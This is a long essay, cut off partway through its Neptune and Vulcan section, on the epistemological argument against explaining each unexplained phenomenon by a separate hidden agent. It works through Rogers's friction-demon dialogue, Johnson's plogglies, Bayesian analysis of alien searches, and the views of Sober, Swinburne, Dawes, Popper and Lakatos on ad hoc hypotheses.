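# The argument against positing a new hidden agent for each unexplained phenomenon

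## The demon theory of friction and the argument drawn from it

A hidden agent is an unobserved being with aims and powers that someone posits to explain an effect. Ghosts and storm gods are hidden agents, and so is a burglar whom nobody saw. In separate-agent explanation, people posit a different hidden agent for each thing they cannot explain, such as one spirit for a fever and another for a failed harvest. According to a long-standing argument in epistemology and the philosophy of science, this practice blocks naturalistic explanation, which is explanation by causes that act in regular ways and can be investigated, without gods or spirits. It also ruins a working model, which is a small set of assumptions that yields predictions about many cases, including new ones.

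The argument against positing a new hidden agent for each unexplained phenomenon goes back at least to *On the Sacred Disease*, a Hippocratic medical text from about 400 BC. A short modern version appears as a comic dialogue in a physics textbook.

### Faustus and the sliding brick

The British physicist Eric Rogers, who taught at Princeton for three decades, asks in *Physics for the Inquiring Mind* (1960) how anyone knows that friction, rather than demons, brings a rolling ball to a stop. He presents the question as an argument between two neighbours, a sceptic called "You" and Faustus, who believes in demons.

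The sceptic asks how demons could produce friction. Faustus answers that they stand in front of moving things and push. This at least sketches a mechanism (the parts and steps by which a cause produces its effect), and it commits Faustus to the claim that there should be demons on the table. The sceptic can see none, even on the roughest table. Faustus then says that they are very small and transparent, which explains nothing more about friction and removes a way of checking his theory.

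The sceptic then mentions ordinary facts about surfaces, and Faustus explains each one with demons. He says that rough tables have more friction because there are more demons on them, that oil reduces friction because it drowns demons, and that a ball rolls farther on a polished table because the polisher has wiped demons off it. Each reply gives the demons another property, but only after the sceptic has mentioned the fact it explains. Nobody in the dialogue can count demons except by measuring friction, so "more demons" carries the same information as "more friction".

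The sceptic then points out that a heavier ball meets more friction, and Faustus replies that more demons push it and that it crushes their bones more. If someone pushes gently on a rough brick, friction exactly balances the push and the brick stays put, up to a limit. Past that limit the brick moves, but friction still resists it. Faustus says that the demons push just hard enough to hold the brick until their strength gives out and they collapse, and that their crackling bones then resist the sliding. This changes his account of how demons cause friction, since they hold back a stationary brick by pushing but a moving one by being crushed. When the sceptic objects that one cannot feel the demons, Faustus suggests rubbing a finger along the table, so he uses friction itself as the evidence for them.

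As a last resort, the sceptic appeals to the laws of dry friction. The drag on a sliding brick is the same at every speed and on every trip, and it is proportional to the force pressing the surfaces together. Physicists write this proportionality as F = μN, where F is the drag, N is the pressing force, and μ is a number they measure once for a given pair of surfaces. Suppose a brick presses on the table with 20 newtons and takes 8 newtons to keep moving. Then μ is 0.4, and stacking an identical brick on top should raise the drag to 16 newtons. The law is a small working model, since one measurement lets physicists predict the drag under loads that nobody has tried.

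Faustus uses demons to explain each law of friction. He says the brick crushes the same number of demons however fast it moves over them. The demons multiply so fast that the brick meets as many on its second trip as on its first. They live in the pores of the surface, and more pressure makes more of them rush out and get crushed.

The demons' fast breeding is hard to reconcile with one of the earlier replies. If demons can replace their losses between two trips of a brick, they should also repopulate a polished table, and polishing should make no lasting difference. The sceptic never raises this objection. Faustus could easily answer it by giving the demons another property, for example that they breed in pores that polish seals.

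### Rogers's verdict, and his concession

By the end Faustus has what Rogers calls "a regular sociology of demons", and the debate is stuck. Faustus can predict from the habits of demons whatever the sceptic can predict from the laws of friction, including the 16 newtons for two bricks, because he copied the habits from the laws.

Rogers concedes that the sceptic's "friction", too, has served only as a name for a set of properties, with no link to any other property of matter. This fairly described how many people understood friction at the time. *Friction*, published in Scientific American in 1951, ranked this familiar phenomenon among the hardest to explain, with surface roughness, molecular cohesion and electrical attraction all proposed as causes. *Logical and information aspects in surface science* (2017) criticises most mechanics textbooks for still introducing the friction laws in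 an "arbitrary and ad hoc manner", as an addition to the laws of mechanics, and notes that the friction laws and the laws of mechanics can contradict each other in certain problems.

Rogers's case against demons also begins with the word "arbitrary", so the concession matters. If the sceptic has only the word "friction" and a list of its properties, the sceptic's explanation is no better than Faustus's, although the list is shorter. The word begins to explain something when someone connects it with something else known about matter, as physicists did when they traced friction to the contact of microscopic high points and the forces between atoms there.

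Rogers's full charge against the demons is that they are arbitrary, unreasonable, "multitudinous" and "over-dressed". Each natural event needs a special demon with peculiar behaviour. The theory therefore needs many kinds of demon, in vast numbers, and its defender has to give each kind whatever habits fit the facts.

Physics teachers have kept the dialogue in circulation. E. Leonard Jossem (2000) posted an abridged version to a mailing list for physics teachers, and Brian McInnes (1998) had earlier credited Rogers on the same list with demonstrating "the versatility of ad hoc theories". An ad hoc hypothesis is an assumption added only to save a theory from a contrary result, with no independent test. The claim that the demons are transparent is a clear example.

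### Plogglies

Wendell Johnson, an American psychologist, had published a shorter parody in *People in Quandaries* (1946). Robert P. Crease retells it in *Meet the demons* (2026). In the parody, people were puzzled that they could rarely find a lead pencil when they needed one, and that when they did, the sharpener was full of shavings. A committee investigated and proposed that little people called plogglies live underground, come into houses at night, gather up the pencils, grind them all away in the sharpener and return underground.

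Johnson mockingly praises the theory for solving two mysteries at once, even though nobody can tell when, where or on what the plogglies will act next. The theory does connect the missing pencils with the shavings, and good explanations often make such connections. But it doesn't help anyone predict which pencils will disappear next, whereas Faustus, when pressed, could at least say what would happen to a heavier brick.

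Johnson also used plogglies in a way that complicates the moral. He taught a popular course at the University of Iowa on general semantics, a programme for making people more aware of how far their words stand from what they have observed. In *Wendell Johnson's Voice*, his son describes a lecture from December 1956 in which Johnson talked about water evaporating from a glass and made the molecular theory sound so improbable that the class laughed. According to his son, Johnson then suggested that a ploggly theory of the vanishing water would be about as rational as the molecular one.

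Taken at face value, this proves too much, because the molecular theory is true. That theory also explains why warm water evaporates faster than cold and why evaporation cools the water left behind, and plogglies explain neither. Still, the lecture usefully shows that being invisible and sounding absurd are not sufficient reasons to reject plogglies, since molecules once had both drawbacks.

### The argument in four premises

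Neither Rogers nor Johnson sets the reasoning out in steps. Spelled out, it runs as follows.

1. An agent with unstated aims and powers fits any observation.
2. Separate agents carry no knowledge from one effect to the next.
3. Each agent adds assumptions that need support.
4. Naming an agent removes the reason to look for a mechanism.

*Conclusion:* the practice of positing a different hidden agent for each unexplained effect gives up prediction, control and naturalistic explanation.

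The dialogue mostly illustrates premise 1. Faustus is never refuted because he has not said beforehand what demons want or what they can do. The word "unstated" is therefore important to the premise. If Faustus had said at the start that demons are a fixed population that no one can drown, the oil would have refuted him.

For premise 2, suppose somebody knows everything about plogglies. This person still has no idea why socks go missing in the wash. If the explanation is a tribe of sock thieves with tastes of their own, then studying plogglies didn't help to explain the missing socks, and studying sock thieves won't help to explain whatever goes missing next.

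Premise 3 is what Rogers means by calling the theory "over-dressed". By the last exchange, the demons are tiny, transparent, mortal and bony, breed quickly, and live in pores. Each of these is a separate claim that could be false, and Faustus's only evidence for any of them is the friction they are meant to explain.

Premise 4 has the least support in the two parodies, though Rogers comes close to it when he describes the deadlock. If people believe plogglies took the pencils, they have little reason to check whether the person at the next desk has been taking them home. Unlike the other three premises, this one is a claim about how people behave once they have an answer, so logic cannot settle it without evidence from history and psychology.

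The premises support different parts of the conclusion. Prediction requires a hypothesis that rules out some outcomes and carries over to new cases. By premise 1, a hidden agent doesn't rule out any outcomes, and by premise 2, a series of hidden agents doesn't carry over to new cases. The argument about control is similar. Faustus knows that oil helps only because the sceptic has told him so, and nothing in his theory would have led him to try graphite. The loss of naturalistic explanation rests mainly on premise 4, since an explanation by regular causes might exist but no one is looking for it. Premise 3 is somewhat separate, because a theory could require many assumptions and still predict very well. It gives a reason to think that the separate-agent explanation is false, in addition to the reasons to think it useless.

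The argument is that people who explain each event by a separate hidden agent would be badly placed to find out whether their explanations are true. It does not show that there are no demons, since a world could contain a different spirit behind every event, and in that world such explanations would be true.

### Prior probability, likelihood and Bayes factor

Premises 1 and 3 are easier to assess using probability. This requires three terms, which the example of a missing parcel can introduce.

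Suppose a parcel due today is not on the doorstep by evening, and that out of every 1,100 parcels missing at the end of the day in this town, 1,000 are late and thieves have taken the other 100. The *prior probability* of a hypothesis is its probability before considering the evidence in question. For theft, it is 100 in 1,100, or about 9%.

Now the owner looks at the courier's website, which lists the parcel as delivered. The *likelihood* is the probability of this evidence if a given hypothesis is true. Thieves take parcels that have reached the doorstep, so the website lists 95 of the 100 stolen ones as delivered, and the likelihood on theft is 0.95. Couriers sometimes press the wrong button, so it also lists 50 of the 1,000 late ones as delivered, and the likelihood on lateness is 0.05. The evidence favours theft over lateness by a *Bayes factor* of 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, which is the first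 likelihood divided by the second.

To combine the evidence with the prior, multiply the odds by the Bayes factor:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × Bayes factor

Before checking the website, the odds of theft against lateness were 100 to 1,000, or 0.1. Afterwards they are 0.1 × 19 = 1.9. Counting parcels gives the same result. Of the 145 missing parcels that show as delivered, thieves took 95, or about 66%.

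So the likelihood on theft is 95%, while the probability of theft is only 66%. People often confuse the two, which makes hidden agents seem better supported than they are. Suppose a spirit eats parcels and always makes the website read "delivered". The likelihood on this hypothesis is 1, which is higher than the likelihood on theft. But the Bayes factor of the spirit against the thief is only 1 / 0.95, or about 1.05, so the website's report barely favours the spirit. If the owner finds the thief far more credible, as most owners would, the difference has to come from the prior probabilities.

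This spirit at least has a stated habit. If someone says only that some spirit was involved, for reasons of its own, there is no obvious value for the likelihood, and we cannot begin the calculation.

### Something hidden, an agent, a new agent each time

Faustus's demons are invisible, they are agents, and he makes them up as he goes along. These features are separate, and the argument is only against the third, although it is easy to reject all three together.

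Scientists routinely posit hidden things. Chemists relied on molecules before anyone could observe them. Crease gives another example. In the 1950s the physicist David Pines proposed that electrons can move collectively in a way that behaves like a particle with no mass and no charge, which he called a demon. A team at the University of Illinois found it in 2023, in a metal called strontium ruthenate. Pines's demon has no aims. It had not been observed, but he had given it definite properties, so experimenters knew what to look for.

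People routinely posit hidden agents in daily life. Nobody saw the parcel thief, but after a look at the courier's website, a thief was the better explanation. The number of effects doesn't count against an agent either. Suppose five parcels vanish from one street in a month, and the residents conclude that a single thief works there on weekday afternoons. They now have a working model, which they can use to predict when the next parcel is at risk and what a camera would show.

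The argument is aimed at positing *a new agent each time*. If the residents blame the five losses on five unconnected beings, each with a private reason for wanting that particular parcel, they have no idea what will happen to the sixth. Five ordinary human thieves would be less bad than five spirits, because people know a fair amount about thieves in general and could apply that knowledge to the next parcel. The trouble is greatest when the agents have no known features in common.

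By this standard, neither parody is a clear example of what it mocks. Plogglies are one kind of being and account for two facts. Faustus's demons, by the time he has finished describing them, are one kind of being with strict habits. Crease distinguishes the two, calling plogglies "one-off" demons and Rogers's demons "law-governed". As he points out, scientists can study and apply the laws of friction without caring whether demons cause friction, so someone who believed in law-governed demons could still be a good engineer.

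The dialogue does show how a hidden agent can be defended against every objection, and how many assumptions that defence adds. The multitude of demons appears only in Rogers's verdict, when he imagines Faustus going on from friction to the rest of nature. If asked why a magnet attracts iron, Faustus would need new demons, because the pushing, drowning and crackling bones of his friction demons do not explain magnetism.

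## Why an agent with unstated aims and powers fits any observation

Premise 1 is easy to believe of the demons in a comic dialogue. It needs more defence as a general claim, because people routinely explain one another's behaviour by aims and powers, and often learn something by doing so.

Astronomers face this problem in practice when they search for intelligent life beyond Earth, because they have no data about the hidden agents they are looking for. *Deconstructing Alien Hunting* (Kipping and Wright, 2023) works out how such a search can teach us nothing and, when it can teach us something, how much we learn from a single result.

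### Aliens that could do anything and hide from anyone

One of the three difficulties Kipping and Wright name is *unbounded explanatory capacity*. Nobody knows what aliens want or can do, so sufficiently advanced aliens could cause any phenomenon, such as a door swinging at night.

*Unbounded avoidance capacity* is the counterpart for searches that find nothing, since a believer can always say that the aliens were too elusive or too advanced to be detected. Life could also go undetected without trying to hide. If a survey of the surface of Mars finds no organisms, some may still live deep underground.

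The remaining difficulty, *incomplete natural understanding*, is a limit on the investigators' knowledge. Someone who argues for aliens by ruling out natural causes can rule out only the known ones.

### What one positive result is worth

The same mathematics applies to any search, whether for planets or for haunted houses. Suppose investigators attach a sensor to a door in each of several houses and record a positive result if the door moves during the night. Two numbers describe how good this test is.

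The *true positive probability* (TPP) is the probability that the test detects a ghost when one is in the house. The *confounding positive probability* (CPP) is the probability that something else, such as a draught or a cat, produces a positive result. Kipping and Wright avoid the usual term "false positive" because a cat can also push a door in a haunted house.

The investigators want to compare two hypotheses. On one of them no house is haunted, so a positive result can come only from cats and draughts, and its probability is CPP. On the other, some fraction f of houses are haunted. A positive result can still come from a cat. If it doesn't, which has probability 1 − CPP, it can come from a ghost, provided that the house is haunted and the sensor works:

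probability of a positive = CPP + (1 − CPP) × f × TPP

Nobody knows f. Kipping and Wright treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally probable beforehand, so f averages one half, and the probability of a positive averages CPP + (1 − CPP) × TPP/2. Dividing this by CPP gives the Bayes factor for one positive result:

K = 1 + (TPP/2)(1/CPP − 1)

Suppose a fairly sensitive test has a TPP of 0.8. If cats and draughts move one door in a hundred, CPP is 0.01. The probability of a positive is then 0.406 if some houses are haunted and 0.01 if none are, so K, the ratio of the two, is 40.6. If cats and draughts move half of all doors, K falls to 1.4. If CPP is 1, K is 1, and the result doesn't change the odds on ghosts.

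The figure of 40.6 depends heavily on the assumption that f averages one half. Someone who expects about one house in a hundred to be haunted gets a K of only 1.8 from the same moving door. But when CPP is 1, K is 1 regardless of what anyone assumes about f or how good the sensor is.

Even though no ordinary door moves every night, investigators can reach a CPP of 1 by recording a positive whenever a ghost could explain what they found. They could say that a ghost pushed the door if it moved, or held it shut if it stayed still. Every house would then give a positive result whether or not ghosts exist. Kipping and Wright call a test like this an "impotent experiment", and they show that a search for anything "consistent with aliens" is one.

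Ghosts that can avoid detection also weaken the test, because they make negative results less informative. The Bayes factor for one negative result is 1 − TPP/2. With a TPP of 0.8 that is 0.6, which is modest evidence against ghosts. Because ghosts might haunt only some houses, even a perfect test would need nine negatives in a row to reduce even odds to 1 to 10. If ghosts can evade any sensor, TPP is 0 and each negative has a Bayes factor of 1, so no number of negatives counts against ghosts.

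Kipping and Wright also write that, if aliens have no limits, the likelihood of any phenomenon approaches 1. This can't be literally true, because on any single hypothesis the probabilities that the door moves and that it stays still add up to 1, so they cannot both be close to 1. We can be certain only that a believer will be able to explain either outcome, which is all that Kipping and Wright's result about impotent experiments needs. It is therefore safer to read premise 1 as the claim that an unspecified agent is *compatible* with every observation, which is much weaker than the claim that it makes every observation probable.

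Investigators who made the milder claim that ghosts could explain anything but seldom interfere would have to say how seldom. In the case of aliens, Kipping and Wright reply that nobody can estimate such a number without a sample of aliens to study. The right value of TPP depends on how evasive the aliens are, so nobody can simply set it at 0.01 without such a sample either. Kipping and Wright make an exception for hypothetical aliens whose behaviour has well-defined limits, so even in the formal version the problem comes from what the believer has left unspecified.

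### Ruling out nature instead

Because the problem comes from the aliens' unknown behaviour, Kipping and Wright recommend leaving it out of the test. Astronomers can instead ask whether a phenomenon is inconsistent with every *known* process, including those of life on Earth. They know enough about these processes to give TPP and CPP actual values. The drawback is that a positive result could mean either aliens or an undiscovered process.

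Let p be the probability that an undiscovered process of this ordinary kind is responsible, given that no known process is. If astronomers are completely sure that no known process is responsible, the odds of aliens against everything else are (1 − p)/p. These odds are better than 10 to 1, a common threshold for "strong evidence", only if p is below 1/11, or about 9.1%. More generally, they are better than O to 1 only if p is below 1/(1 + O). Kipping and Wright call this general condition the Alien Hunter's Criterion.

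In practice astronomers are never completely sure, and the full formula allows for this:

odds of aliens = (1 − p) / (p + 1/(πK))

Here K is the Bayes factor for "no known process did this" against "some known process did", and π is the prior odds of the same two hypotheses. With even prior odds and a K of 40.6, p has to be below about 6.9%. Better data of the same kind can raise K and so raise that limit towards 9.1%, but never past it, because such data have no bearing on p.

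So everything depends on p, which is a judgement about things nobody knows. Such judgements can shift, as they have for oxygen in the atmospheres of distant planets. Researchers at first thought that large amounts of oxygen could build up without life only on planets outside the habitable zone, the range of distances from a star where liquid water is possible. They have mostly dropped that view since identifying several ways the gas can be produced without life, and there may be others that nobody has thought of. Astronomers were also unsure for a while whether the first pulsar was evidence of aliens or of new physics.

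Kipping and Wright apply the criterion to unidentified flying objects. If an observer who never misremembers or hallucinates reports an object that nobody can identify, the object certainly exists, so K is infinite. But p is now the probability that an unidentified object is something other than an alien craft, and nobody can plausibly put that below 9% merely because the observer failed to recognise the object, which may have been a balloon or a drone.

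The case would be stronger if the object did something no known craft can do. Then p might really be small, but observers make mistakes, and someone would have to measure how often by testing them in a place certain to contain no aliens. If the hypothesis is that powerful aliens visit every part of the Earth, there is no such place, and CPP stays unknown.

The most promising case Kipping and Wright discuss is a radio message. A bare signal confined to a narrow band of frequencies might come from a spy satellite or some new kind of star. A long message dense with information would be much harder to attribute to an unknown natural process, and they think p may already be low enough for such a message.

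The inference from "no natural process" to "aliens" works only on the assumption that gods and spirits do not exist. That assumption is reasonable in astronomy, but it matters for hidden agents in general. Without it, the remaining probability of 1 − p must be divided among aliens, ghosts and any other proposed being. Ruling out natural processes could then support the claim that *some* agent was at work without giving any reason to name one rather than another.

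### Sober on aims chosen to suit the data

The American philosopher Elliott Sober argues that a believer who states the agent's aims and abilities can always choose them to suit the data, and that a hypothesis fitted to the data in this way has passed no test. He makes this argument in *What Is Wrong with Intelligent Design?* (2007) against intelligent design, the view that a designer made complex adaptations such as the vertebrate eye.

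Sober rejects the more common complaint that intelligent design is unfalsifiable. For the philosopher Karl Popper, a hypothesis is falsifiable if it logically rules out some possible observation. By this standard, the hypothesis that there is an all-powerful being whose top priority was to make everything purple is falsifiable, and false. Even the bare claim that a designer made the vertebrate eye is falsifiable, since it implies that vertebrates have eyes. But the rival hypotheses imply this too, so the existence of eyes cannot favour any of these hypotheses over the others.

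People have to add further assumptions to get predictions on which the rivals disagree. This is not a fault in itself, since most theories need such help, as the physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem stressed. Sober gives the example of an eclipse, which the laws of optics don't predict until somebody adds the positions of the Earth, Moon and Sun. But astronomers can find out those positions without assuming that the laws of optics under test are true, and without using the eclipse itself. Sober requires the same independent support for assumptions about a designer's aims.

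He uses a short logical argument to show what happens if people ignore the requirement about the data. Suppose there was an eclipse on Tuesday. Then the following statement about plogglies, the pencil thieves of Wendell Johnson's parody, is true: "Either plogglies do not steal pencils, or there was an eclipse on Tuesday." Together with the theory that plogglies do steal pencils, this statement implies that there was an eclipse. The theory therefore appears to predict an astronomical event, and the same trick works for any theory and any known fact. It works only because the eclipse itself was the reason for accepting the added statement. Similarly, when someone looks at an eye and then announces that the designer wanted an eye like that, the eye itself is the reason for accepting the claim about the designer.

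The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2013), who defends explanations that appeal to God, argues that if a thing realises some value, God normally has a reason to bring it about. He concludes that the platypus exists in part to make us laugh, though he adds that evolution explains the platypus far better. But almost anything is amusing, useful or instructive to somebody, so a person who reasons this way can usually find an aim.

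Sober notes that some advocates of intelligent design admit they know nothing about the designer's aims. Phillip Johnson, one of the best known, called the designer's motives "mysterious" and "inscrutable". Archaeologists, by contrast, already know a fair amount about what people want and can do when they decide that a chipped stone is a tool. *Potential Theistic Explanations* (2010), a commentary on this debate, points out that Sober accepts inferences to an agent in such cases.

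*Where the Design Argument Goes Wrong* (2022) replies that Sober's requirement is too strict, because it would also forbid everyday reasoning that is clearly sound. For example, someone might come home and find every blue book gone from the shelves and all the others in place. It would be sensible to conclude that somebody took the blue books, even if this person had never heard of anybody who wants blue books and inferred that aim only from which books were missing.

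Sober could answer that the owner does have very general independent evidence that people can tell colours apart and carry books, and that some have odd tastes. This seems a fair answer, but it weakens his requirement, since it makes knowing roughly what kind of agent is involved enough. We don't know even that much about an unknown kind of being.

### Swinburne on explaining by a person's choice

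Decades before this objection, the British philosopher Richard Swinburne argued that it is legitimate to explain nature by the intentions of an unseen agent. In *The Argument from Design*, Swinburne (1968) distinguishes two ways of explaining an event. A scientist explains it by laws of nature acting on an earlier state of the world. But when a man marries Jane rather than Anne, people explain the marriage by his choice and his reasons for it. Swinburne calls this second kind *personal explanation* and holds that nobody has reduced it to the first. *Swinburne's Design Argument*, a lecture on his work, lists the agent's purposes, beliefs and powers as the parts of such an explanation.

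Swinburne uses personal explanation to argue for a god. Scientists explain a law of nature by deriving it from a more general law, so they cannot explain the most general laws. But people sometimes produce regular sequences by choice, as when a singer sings a song. Perhaps an agent also produces the regularities that science cannot explain.

He compares this with how physicists came to believe that gases consist of particles. Billiard balls bouncing around in a box press on its walls. A gas presses on the walls of its container in a similar way, so it probably consists of something like very small balls. In such reasoning, the unseen cause should resemble the familiar one except where the evidence forces a difference, and each forced difference weakens the case. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an elastic solid called the aether, but they had to give it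 so many properties unlike those of any normal solid or liquid that the argument for it became very weak.

This standard is more demanding than it may look. It allows hidden agents, but their aims and powers have to come from known agents, and every departure counts against them. Faustus's demons would do badly, since they are tiny and transparent and live in the pores of a table. Swinburne's god also departs a long way from the human model, having no body and immense power. Swinburne concedes that this weakens his argument, and he declines to say how strong the remaining analogy is, only that his whole argument depends on it.

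Swinburne also gives one of the best arguments for premise 1, though he made it for a different purpose. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, had said that we may give a cause only those qualities that are just sufficient to produce its effect. Swinburne replies that this rule would put an end to science, because someone who reports only that an event E has a cause with "E-producing characteristics" has taught us nothing. But a spirit known only to have wanted E and been able to bring it about has only those characteristics, so by Swinburne's own standard, naming it explains nothing.

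The same difficulty arises when Swinburne argues for one god against Hume's suggestion of many. If several gods had ordered the universe, Swinburne says, we should expect different workmanship in different places, such as slightly different laws of gravity. The laws are the same everywhere, so he infers a single god. But his expectation assumes the gods would work separately, each in its own style. Hume compared them to the many people who build one ship, and shipbuilders usually follow a common plan. Many gods could therefore explain either uniform or varying laws, depending on how we assume they work.

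Swinburne and Sober agree that people can explain things by an agent's intentions when they know enough about the agent, but they disagree about what counts as enough. Swinburne thinks a close enough resemblance to human agents may be sufficient, whereas Sober sees no independent evidence of what a designer of eyes would want.

### Dawes's constraint and the panda's thumb

The philosopher Gregory Dawes looks for a limit that would apply even to an agent nobody had met. In *Theism and Explanation* (2009), he agrees with Sober that people may not simply invent aims to match what they see. But he argues that anyone who explains an event by an agent's intentions already assumes that the agent is rational. According to *Potential Theistic Explanations*, a rational agent's action has to be consistent with the agent's beliefs and desires, likely to achieve its aim, and efficient, taking the least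 time and effort as far as the agent knows.

People often fail to choose the best means to their aims for excusable reasons, such as ignorance or weakness of will. Someone opens the fridge for a slice of cake that another person has already eaten, or resolves to give up alcohol and then has a drink. A god who knows everything, can do anything and has no weakness of will would not have these excuses. Dawes therefore proposes an *optimality condition*, under which a god's supposed aim can potentially explain a fact only if we can conceive of no better way for the god to have achieved that aim.

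His main example is the panda's thumb. A panda has five ordinary digits plus a spur of bone that it uses to strip bamboo. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that a truly intelligent designer would have given it something more efficient. Sober thinks Gould had no right to say this, because he did not know what a designer would have wanted. Dawes thinks the form of Gould's argument was sound, although Gould never properly stated the aim he was testing.

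Suppose someone does state the agent's aim and powers, and says that an all-powerful god wanted pandas to strip bamboo as efficiently as possible. A better tool than a crude spur of bone is easy to imagine, and this god could have supplied one. This explanation therefore does not fit every observation, and the fact that pandas have only the spur is enough to refute it.

The defender can instead say that the god wanted pandas to eat slowly so that the bamboo would last. A clumsy thumb serves that aim, but a god who can do anything could also have made bamboo grow faster or given pandas a smaller appetite, so this aim may well fail the condition too. A third proposal is that the god wanted pandas to have exactly the thumb they have. This meets the condition, because there is no better way to get exactly that thumb than to make it. The same proposal would also meet the condition if pandas had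 hooks, tweezers or no thumb at all.

Dawes's condition therefore restricts which means can go with which aim, but leaves the defender free to choose the aim. In a review of *Theism and Explanation*, the philosopher Bradley Monton argues that whatever happens, someone can postulate a god who would want it. Dawes believes that some states of affairs would rule out every such explanation. His example is pointless suffering, which an all-powerful and morally perfect god would not bring about. Monton answers that not everyone thinks of God as all-powerful and morally perfect, and that some standard replies to the problem of evil allow for suffering that looks pointless to us.

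Monton holds that any state of affairs is compatible with some explanations that appeal to a god and incompatible with others. This is also the most defensible form of premise 1. No observation can refute the claim that some agent or other is responsible, because even if it rules out one fully described agent, as happened with the efficient panda-maker, a defender can always describe another.

A defender gains nothing by choosing the agent's description after seeing the evidence. Suppose that, before anyone had seen a panda, there were ten equally credible aims that a panda-making god might have, and that only one of them leads to the thumb that pandas have. If the defender leaves the aim open, the likelihood of the thumb is 1/10. Naming the one aim that fits raises the likelihood to 1 but cuts the prior probability to a tenth of what it was, because the other nine aims were equally credible.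 The product of the prior and the likelihood is therefore unchanged. Sober would add that in real cases nobody can make such a list of aims.

A defender who accepts Dawes's condition has to name a specific divine intention, not just a divine plan, and give some reason to believe in that intention other than the fact it is meant to explain. The defender also has to accept that an inefficient thumb or an apparently pointless evil may refute the proposal. Dawes thinks such explanations are unlikely ever to meet the condition.

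Dawes also admits that we can have only modest confidence when we judge that no better means existed, because we do not know what options are open to a god. A defender of the panda-maker can appeal to this ignorance and say that a better thumb would have had some bad effect that we can't foresee. But the same ignorance makes it harder to claim that the god's aim explains the thumb, since we would be equally unable to say what else the god might have done. Dawes accepts that, as a result, nobody can ever be confident that a particular explanation of this kind has any force.

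A rational agent with perfect knowledge and unlimited power would not choose a poor means to its aim. The demons and ghosts of folklore mostly have neither. A demon can be weak or badly informed, so a poor choice of means proves very little. Assuming that the demon is rational rules out nothing until the believer states its beliefs and powers as well as its aim.

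## Rescuing a theory by adding another agent

An observation may contradict the theory even when a believer has said what a demon wants, knows and can do. The believer must then drop the demon or add something to the theory. Faustus always added properties, such as transparency and fast breeding. He could equally have added a second agent, such as a spirit that keeps demons off polished tables. Scientists also add to their theories when predictions fail, and one such addition led to the discovery of a planet. Since the 1930s, philosophers have tried to say which additions are legitimate, and they usually call the others "ad hoc".

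### Popper's rule for additions

In *Falsifiability*, a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), Karl Popper admits that logic alone never forces anyone to abandon a theory. Its defenders can blame the instruments, call the experimenter a liar, or add an assumption that removes the conflict. He therefore proposes a rule that scientists should accept an added hypothesis only if it makes the theory more testable, meaning that the theory rules out more possible observations with the addition than without it. He allows a few harmless exceptions, such as blaming error for an odd measurement that nobody can repeat.

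Faustus's claim that demons are transparent breaks this rule, since an empty-looking table no longer counts against his theory. Adding a spirit that guards polished tables whenever they happen to stay slippery would be no better. But if Faustus says that the spirit rests on Sundays, friction on those tables should rise every Sunday and fall again on Monday. By Popper's standard this version is an improvement because it can be tested, even though sliding a brick across a polished table over one weekend would probably refute it.

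Popper misjudged his own example of a bad addition. In 1887 the American physicists Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through the aether by comparing light travelling in two directions at right angles, but found no difference. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz separately proposed that every object moving through the aether shrinks along its direction of motion by just enough to conceal the effect. At the Earth's orbital speed the shrinkage is about five parts in a billion, or six centimetres across the planet. Popper wrote that this hypothesis had no falsifiable consequences. In 1959 the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum pointed out that it implied a modified apparatus would give different results as its speed through the aether changed. An experiment by Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike had already found no such change. Popper conceded the error in a footnote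 and argued instead that the contraction hypothesis was less testable than Einstein's special relativity, and so more ad hoc.

Ad hoc additions may not always lower testability. Suppose that bread from one region of France fails to nourish people, and someone amends "all bread nourishes" to make an exception of that region. In *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses* (2018), Samuel Schindler agrees with earlier critics that the amended claim is no less testable. If it means that bread from the region never nourishes, it replaces one forbidden observation with another. This is a good objection to defining "ad hoc" by a loss of testability, but not to Popper's rule, which requires additions to increase testability.

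### Lakatos on series of theories

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that Popper was too quick to condemn theories that scientists sensibly keep. His *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* describes an imaginary physicist who uses Newton's laws to calculate the path of a small planet. When the planet strays from that path, the physicist proposes that an unseen planet is pulling on it, calculates where the unseen planet must be, and waits three years for a telescope large enough to show it. The telescope shows nothing, so the physicist proposes that a cloud of dust is hiding the unseen planet. A satellite finds no cloud, so the physicist proposes that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments. A second satellite finds no field. Somebody then proposes another addition, or everyone forgets the matter.

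This physicist behaves rather like Faustus, and Lakatos's point is that defenders of the best theories can always do so. Unlike Faustus's transparent demons, though, each of the physicist's additions gives astronomers something to look for that they had no other reason to expect.

Lakatos therefore judges a whole series of theories, which he calls a research programme. Each theory adds something to the last to deal with an awkward result. Defenders of the programme protect a "hard core", such as Newton's laws, by changing a "protective belt" of other assumptions. Lakatos (1970), in *Science as Successful Prediction*, calls the series *theoretically progressive* if each new theory predicts some novel fact, one that earlier knowledge made improbable or even impossible. It is *empirically progressive* if some of those predictions turn out to be true. A series is progressive if it meets both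 conditions and *degenerating* if it doesn't.

By this standard, a theory gets little credit for fitting the facts. Lakatos gives Marxism as an example of degeneration in his radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973). Marxists had predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrially developed society. It happened in Russia, and they explained why afterwards. Edmond Halley, by contrast, used Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet, and it returned as predicted after his death.

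Lakatos sets no deadline for giving up on a research programme, which may take decades to produce its first success. He says it is not dishonest to stay with a degenerating programme and try to improve it, so long as its defenders keep its record public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* says such programmes "can sometimes stage a comeback". This makes his account more faithful to the history of science than Popper's, but much less useful for deciding when to stop believing in something.

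### Neptune and Vulcan

Astronomers have actually made the first move in Lakatos's story twice. By the 1840s they knew that Uranus was straying from its calculated path. Urbain Le Verrier in Paris and John Couch Adams in Cambridge each supposed that an unseen planet was responsible and calculated its mass and orbit. On 23 September 1846 Johann Galle, in Berlin, found Neptune within a degree of the position Le Verrier had predicted. Since planets keep close to a single band around the sky, a random guess along that band would come that close about once in 180 tries.

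Le Verrier then turned to Mercury, as William Sheehan and Tony Misch (2016) recount in *A special centennial*. Mercury's orbit is an ellipse, and the point nearest the Sun moves slowly around the Sun. The pull of the other planets explained 527 arcseconds of this movement per century, but in 1859 Le Verrier found 38 more that it did not explain. Simon Newcomb later corrected this excess to 43. An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree, so the excess takes more than 8,000 years to add up to one degree.

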